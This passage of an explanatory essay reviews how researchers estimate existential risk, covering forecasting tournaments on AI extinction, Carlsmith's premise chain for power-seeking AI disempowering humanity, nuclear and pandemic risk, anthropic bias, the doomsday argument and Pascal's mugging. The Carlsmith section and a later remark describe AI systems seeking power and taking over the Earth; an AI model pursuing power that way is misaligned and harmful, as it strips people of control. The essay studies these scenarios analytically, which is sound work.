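| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert estimates for AI come from only about 30 specialists. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the danger from AI and least about nuclear war.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. In both groups, people with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by AI. The superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better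 at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know their colleagues more than how well they can forecast risks up to 2100.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about whether AGI would cause extinction as well as about when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The superforecasters must therefore have doubted that AGI would kill everyone even if it came soon. Several teams pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have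 little reason to make the great effort needed to find them. Others replied that it might use engineered viruses or make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other aim.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have mainly looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests a general difference in outlook, because the arguments about viruses have little to do with those about AI.

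In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Recruitment probably explains part of the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been the most worried. These figures appear in an online discussion of the institute's announcement, where one reader raised the more basic problem that answers can depend on how the question is asked. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000,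 than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this.

The tournament offers some support for the field's focus on AI. The superforecasters, few of whom had links to effective altruism, thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when the superforecasters had to divide $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything, they put nuclear war first.

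### Checking forecasts against events

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the 172. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups also expected clean technology to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50.

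Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own subject and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

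The institute had hoped to learn from the short-term questions whose long-term estimates to trust, but people who did well on them were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI are a reason to doubt their sense of how fast AI improves, but they don't show that AI is more likely to kill everyone.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either, because extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts and survival would barely distinguish between them. A forecaster who put the risk from AI at 3 per cent gave survival a 97 per cent chance, while one who put it at 0.38 per cent gave survival a 99.62 per cent chance. The ratio of those chances is 1.027, so survival would be extremely weak evidence for the lower estimate. Humanity would have to survive about 112 separate dangers, each with the same two estimates, before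 the evidence favoured the lower one by 20 to 1.

Researchers can use records to test predictions about what comes before a catastrophe. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent. Their median was 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. A panel that repeatedly underestimates progress should probably expect AGI sooner, and its estimate of the risk this century may then rise too.

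The panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period by 2100. Panellists answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert's estimate was 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one. The median expert also attributed about 30 per cent of the century's total catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario, and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

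By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario was closer to the truth, but whether rapid progress implies a 10 per cent risk will still be a matter of opinion. Panellists also estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median expert estimate was 62 per cent. Forecasts like this are a better test of the panel's judgement about harm because people will be able to check them.

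### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Forecasters can divide a question as large as extinction into smaller ones. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070, with disastrous results. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities to get the overall estimate.

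| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and have advanced skills | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
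| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result depends heavily on premises that are hard to judge. Carlsmith sets two of his figures at 40 per cent, and these concern the difficulty of making safe systems and people's ability to stop unsafe ones. If his other figures stay the same, raising both to 80 per cent brings the total to about 21 per cent, and lowering both to 10 per cent brings it to 0.3 per cent. Reasonable people hold views across that range, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

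Yudkowsky and others object that long chains of premises tend to give estimates that are too low. Ten premises with a probability of 80 per cent each multiply to only 11 per cent, and an author can always lower the total by adding another. People are also bad at imagining that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage on purpose, earlier safeguards have failed badly, and an estimate of 40 per cent for the next step may still reflect confidence formed in the present world. If Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises were each 15 percentage points too low, the total would be about 12 per cent, more than twice his figure.

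A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power, so it omits dictators who use obedient AI and the slow accumulation of smaller harms. Someone who agreed with all six numbers would therefore have to put the total risk from AI above 5 per cent.

Splitting a problem up can also make the estimate too high. A writer who lists 20 independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a 1 per cent chance ends up with an 18 per cent chance that at least one will happen. Few people can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one, yet with the lower figure the total would be only 2 per cent. The method is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Two people whose totals are 1 and 20 per cent can compare their estimates for each premise to see where they differ most, then look for evidence on that premise.

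### Pandemics and nuclear war

Researchers have more evidence when part of the danger has happened before. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence for each of the main risks. It cites a study that used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. The evidence comes only from a species that survived, and modern societies may be more fragile than earlier ones, but this upper bound is far tighter than any available for AI.

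Diseases have a long record too. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous people there. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself.

These records are little help in judging the risk from a virus that someone designed to be worse than any natural one. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and no past epidemic helps to estimate what they would do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" in a 2017 paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, though they did not rule it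 out. Ord put the chance at 1 in 30.

For nuclear war, a simple calculation can give a starting point. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without it. After 80 years without an attack, this gives 1 in 82, or about 1.2 per cent a year. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one nuclear attack by 2100 would be about 59 per cent. A common variant adds only half a year of each kind, which roughly halves the annual chance and gives about 36 per cent by 2100.

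So the record leaves a wide range even for this one step. In it, 1962 counts as another year without a war, although Kennedy thought the odds of war then were between one in three and even. The later steps are more uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study estimating that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, mostly from famine in a nuclear winter. Another group of modellers expects much less soot and a milder result. Almost nothing in the record shows whether the survivors of the worse case would die out, though ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction would be unlikely as a direct result.

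Comparing Ord's estimates with the superforecasters' medians shows where a partial record helps.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
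| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters', because he included permanent collapse and dystopia and allowed 20 more years. That cannot explain why the two columns are nearly equal for nuclear war but differ by a factor of 26 for AI and 330 for engineered pathogens. The estimates are closest for risks with some history or physics to study, and furthest apart for the emerging technologies that the field was created to think about. Both Ord and the superforecasters consider AI the most likely of these causes, but the superforecasters rate it 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens, while Ord rates it three times as likely.

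### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the field's methods in 2020. They judged each by how rigorous it was, how well it handled uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and how useful its results were to policymakers. They concluded that no single method was best for every purpose. Their main complaint was that researchers often relied on figures from poor uses of a method when better ones existed.

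By those standards, a single expert's estimate is easy to obtain and quote, but its rigour depends entirely on the expert. Surveys show how far opinions vary, although quoting only the median loses that information. Tournaments require people to give reasons and face objections, but they take months of work, which half the experts in 2022 did not finish. Decomposition shows the reasoning most clearly, provided that the author publishes a range for each premise as well as a single number. Historical frequencies are the most rigorous evidence, but they cover only part of any extinction scenario.

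The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a trustworthy probability needs either a set of similar past events or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of similar events, and astronomers who track asteroids have a well-tested theory. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on judgement, and nobody can measure how good their judgement is about events this rare. In their view, putting a number on such a guess makes it look like knowledge, and a government should not restrict people's freedom on that basis.

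The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar list estimates of the risk from AI that range from 0.0005 per cent, from the writer James Fodor, to Ord's 10 per cent. The highest is 20,000 times the lowest. Some of that gap reflects different definitions and dates, but its size suggests that the estimates are too unreliable for most purposes.

The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number, because whatever they do assumes something about the probability. Bostrom relied on the same point in 2002 when he defined risk by subjective probability. Suppose a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, and an $8 billion safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. The measure is worth the money if that risk is above 0.001 per cent. Officials who reject it must think the risk is lower than that, the measure would not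 work, or they should value lives less.

This reply is strongest for cheap measures. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is hundreds of times higher than the 0.001 per cent at which the $8 billion measure breaks even, so they and the experts should both approve of it despite disagreeing about the exact risk. If the measure cost $8 trillion, perhaps because it delayed useful technology for years, the break-even risk would be 1 per cent. The measure would then be worthwhile at the experts' 3 per cent but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters a great deal in this case, because the decision depends on a disagreement that no forecasting record has been able to settle. The claim that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess, with even less evidence behind it.

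## Reasoning with possible errors, survivor bias and enormous stakes

Physicists can calculate some risks instead of relying on expert opinion, and the probabilities they get are often very small. These figures can still mislead if the calculation contains a mistake. Existential risk researchers have also asked how much humanity can learn from having survived so far, and whether a tiny risk deserves attention when the whole future is at stake.

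### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, and this would be true even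 if the report had called the disaster impossible.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

A calculation can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, understood the relevant theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Simple slips are common even when lives depend on the answer. For example,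 hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the particle collider. Some people feared the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create "strangelets", clumps of hypothetical matter that might convert the Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars are still there. One analysis, which involved about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

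The safety case for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, used several arguments so that if one failed, another could cover for it. The first was that any tiny black holes the machine made would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that were just as dangerous. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, but arguments that rely on the same physics give less protection.

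Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more work. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the second term in the formula had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

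Nobody had justified a higher probability either. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the feared event likely, and the one in a thousand in the first example was also a guess. The formula is more useful for exposing false confidence than for producing a new estimate. Nobody can be sure enough of having made no mistake to justify a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, yet Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the CERN safety case, spoke of such probabilities at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

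Ord and colleagues argue that giving weight to tiny doubts does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but they say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper, and conclude that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their argument is wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should still be raised to about one in 10 million.

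In the debate about AI, the correction matters most for extreme estimates. Fodor's figure of 0.0005 per cent is the lowest in the Forecasting Research Institute's list. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that his reasoning was wrong, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the estimate would rise about 20-fold, to about 0.01 per cent. The same doubts would leave an estimate of 10 per cent almost unchanged. Such doubts also lower very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of disaster but has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 10 per cent, the overall estimate is about 81 per cent.

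### Evidence from survival

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a gap in the safety case for Brookhaven's collider, which had by then been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that planets rarely meet with disaster, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if some cosmic process sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would live in regions that had escaped, and would find no such disaster in their past. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence is available only to those in a position to observe it.

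*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to measure the bias. The model has 1,000 planets with life, each of which had a 50 per cent chance of a huge catastrophe in the past. After a catastrophe, life has only a 10 per cent chance of recovering and producing observers. About 500 planets escape catastrophe and another 50 recover, so observers live on 550 planets. Only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, show signs of a past catastrophe. Observers who took that share as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

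| Chance that observers exist after a catastrophe | Apparent risk, when the true risk is 50% | Size of the underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 1% | 50 times |

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars large enough to prevent observers from existing. The bias is small for disasters that leave many survivors. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the decades without one since 1945 are evidence about the chance of such a war, though not about the chance that one would kill everyone.

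Researchers can partly avoid survivor bias by looking at places whose destruction would not have affected anyone on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. This test does not work for "vacuum decay", in which space itself would change into a more stable state, because the change would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming.

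For that case they used the Earth's age. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such events happen less than about once in a billion years in any one place. They put the collider's annual risk below one in a trillion, because natural collisions of the dangerous kind should be at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in a collider.

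Adrian Kent, a mathematician at Cambridge, found an error in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which had set out to correct someone else's safety argument. The paper had applied the reasoning about the Earth's age to disasters other than vacuum decay, such as asteroid impacts. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early, so its date of formation is not evidence about the rate. The revised version thanks Kent and uses the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent also objected that, on the most cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only 10 times as frequent as the collider's.

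Humanity's survival so far can still be used to estimate limits on natural extinction risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about 10 per cent. They therefore treated the first figure as an almost certain upper limit and the second as a likely one. They argue that survivor bias is unlikely to affect these limits, which are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals. Those rates are less exposed to survivor bias because people could still be here to study the fossils if many of those species had died out sooner.

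None of these limits applies to a danger that people have only just created. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude engineered microbes and nanotechnology from their limit for this reason. AGI belongs in the same group, because humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years without it is no evidence about what would happen once it existed.

### The doomsday argument

Some philosophers and physicists believe people can learn about humanity's future from their own place in its history. The doomsday argument, developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and by Leslie, is usually explained with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that they picked the small urn.

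The argument treats people as the balls, numbered in order of birth. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today will have fairly typical numbers. If it spreads to other planets and lasts for a very long time, they will be among the very first. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) defines *R* as the number of people who would ever live in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. On the doomsday argument, anyone who learns that they were born early should multiply the odds of a short future by *R*. If *R* is 1,000, an initial estimate of 1 per cent for the chance of early extinction rises to 91 per cent. *R* could easily be a billion, which would turn even a one in a million chance into a near certainty.

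This reasoning depends on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that people should think of themselves as a random sample from all observers in some "reference class". But researchers don't agree on how to choose the class. It might contain every member of *Homo sapiens*, or earlier hominins too, or only people who have thought about the doomsday argument. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that such choices could easily change the probabilities tenfold, and that at least one choice would make settling the galaxy more likely instead of less.

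Others cancel the argument with the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. A long-lived civilisation contains *R* times as many people as a short-lived one, so existing at all favours it by a factor of *R*, while being born early counts against it by the same factor. Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. The assumption would also restore the evidence from past survival, because a universe with fewer disasters contains more observers.

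Strangely, a philosopher who accepted the self-indication assumption could be almost certain, without making any observations, that the universe contains an immense number of observers. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković judged the arguments for the assumption either flawed or inconclusive. However, *The Noonday Argument* (2021) finds the same fault in the doomsday argument, whose supporters become extremely confident about the distant future without having observed any of it.

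Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin offer a milder version. If the universe contains many civilisations and a known share of them last a long time, the original argument fails, because every civilisation has early members and being one is no evidence of which kind one belongs to. But nobody knows the share. If most civilisations lasted a long time, nearly all observers would live late in one, so being early suggests that fewer of them do. With many reasonable starting assumptions, the result is only slightly pessimistic. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), Simpson's defence of the argument, is more pessimistic and puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent a year, which would amount to about 18 per cent over a century.

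Even a sound doomsday argument would be of little use to a funder, who could not tell from it whether AGI, a virus or a war would be the cause.

### Astronomical stakes

The belief that humanity could last a very long time also led to the field's best-known argument about value. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each of its roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling them. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

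Bostrom argued that these figures are a much stronger reason to be careful than to hurry, because a delay loses a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that time.

The argument assumes that creating additional happy people is good, that their value adds up without diminishing, and that it counts about the same whenever they live. Bostrom allowed for these assumptions to be weakened somewhat. If only people alive today mattered, and none could live long enough to share in the settlement of space, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. He thought this loss would be comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease, and that preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

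In 2013 Bostrom put the number of possible future lives at 10<sup>52</sup> or more. He claimed that even if this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. In the forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader could not reproduce this result. Multiplying the figures gives 10<sup>30</sup> lives, but Bostrom's wording amounts to 10<sup>20</sup>, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. The conclusion would have been the same either way, because with stakes this large almost any probability is enough to support it.

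### Pascal's mugging

Many people suspect something is wrong with a rule that lets such tiny probabilities settle a decision. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (1 in 10<sup>16</sup>) chance that the man can and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra days of happy life. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, while the expected return is 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ 10<sup>16</sup>, or 100 days. Pascal wants to maximise expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

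The rewards in the story are finite, so mathematical puzzles about infinity cannot explain the problem away. The problem also arises without magic. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect humanity's long-term future.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the problem has little to do with AI, because people who warn of disaster put its probability far above Pascal's. This is a good answer for a large government programme that might lower the risk by a percentage point, but a single donor or researcher makes a much smaller difference. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would on average have lowered it by one in a million. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this with voting, which many people consider sensible although one vote almost never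 decides an election. The probabilities are comparable in size, but people can count votes and study past elections, whereas nobody can check whether a research project made extinction less likely.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if a claim implies one person controls the fate of many others, its probability should be reduced in proportion to how many, since very few people can have such control. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty" and reports Yudkowsky's objection that it could lead people to dismiss such a claim even when they had enough evidence to take it seriously. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. An enormous estimate is often a sign of a mistake, as Ord and colleagues would agree, but even a small chance that it is correct may be enough to dominate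 the decision.

People can also give up maximising expected value in its simple form, for example by putting an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day. But then, once the world was close to the limit, saving billions more people would count for almost nothing.

Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. This would protect Pascal, but it fails when many people take the same small risk. Ten million laboratories could each run an experiment with slightly less than a one in a billion chance of ending the world. Each would ignore the danger, but together they would create a risk of almost 1 per cent. Some people would stop using numbers for extreme risks altogether, but they would then need another way to compare them.

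### Thorstad's model

Thorstad raises a different problem, which remains even for someone who is happy to maximise expected value. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he uses a model that he credits to Ord, and in a 2022 working paper to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

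*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves all later risks as they were. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If it survives, it gains this century's value plus the expected value of all later centuries, which is

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

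The gain from the action is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. When risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor.

| Risk in every century | Rise in chance of survival from a 10% cut now | Expected value if humanity survives this century | Gain from the cut |
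|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. That is a great deal, but far less than the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, which assume that humanity can survive for roughly a billion years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average about 1 in 14 million.

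Thorstad tests several changes in assumptions that might restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. If value grows so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10 per cent cut in risk gains half a century's value when the risk is a constant 20 per cent, and 500 centuries' value when it is 0.02 per cent. Faster growth raises both numbers but widens the gap between them. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which hardly anyone claims to know how to do, gains only about 0.56 centuries' value at a risk of 20 per cent. In each case, people who think the danger is high and will stay high have less reason to see astronomical value in reducing it.

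He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than, for example, fighting poverty. He does not conclude that such work is a waste of money. Some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people already alive.

### Whether the danger is temporary

The astronomical conclusion returns if the present danger is temporary. Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", which begins when a civilisation invents technologies that can destroy it and ends if it learns to control them. If the risk were *r* this century and a much lower *r*<sub>L</sub> in every later one, surviving this century would be worth *v*/*r*<sub>L</sub>, and the gain from the cut would be

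*fr* × *v*/*r*<sub>L</sub>

The risks no longer cancel out. The table shows what Thorstad finds a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries of value, if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

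The danger has to fall a long way, and it has to do so soon. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The person in danger for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, but the person in danger for a year will almost certainly die whatever happens on the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

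Most of those who give high estimates expect the danger to pass. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers only the next hundred years. But Thorstad thinks their reasons are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, without explaining how wisdom would cut the risk hundreds of times over. Thorstad argues that political unity, for example, would be too small a change to reduce the risk that much. Some countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as those countries' governments do.

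The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. He concludes that a sensible society would move workers and research into safety until the risk fell towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the field worries mainly about technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that could deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it. Governments may not spend sensibly either, because each would like the others to pay.

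Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall disputes Thorstad's treatment of space but suspects that humanity will not last in the long run without "a real game-changer".

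Many people in the field think AGI could greatly reduce later risks, since Bostrom and others expect a superintelligence with good goals to protect people from other dangers. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it for another time. This is a large omission, because reducing the risk from AGI would be very valuable if AGI works as hoped. Suppose AGI is this century's only danger and carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that a successful AGI would lower the risk in every later century to 1 in 10,000. Cutting the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would then gain, on average, 100 centuries' worth of value.

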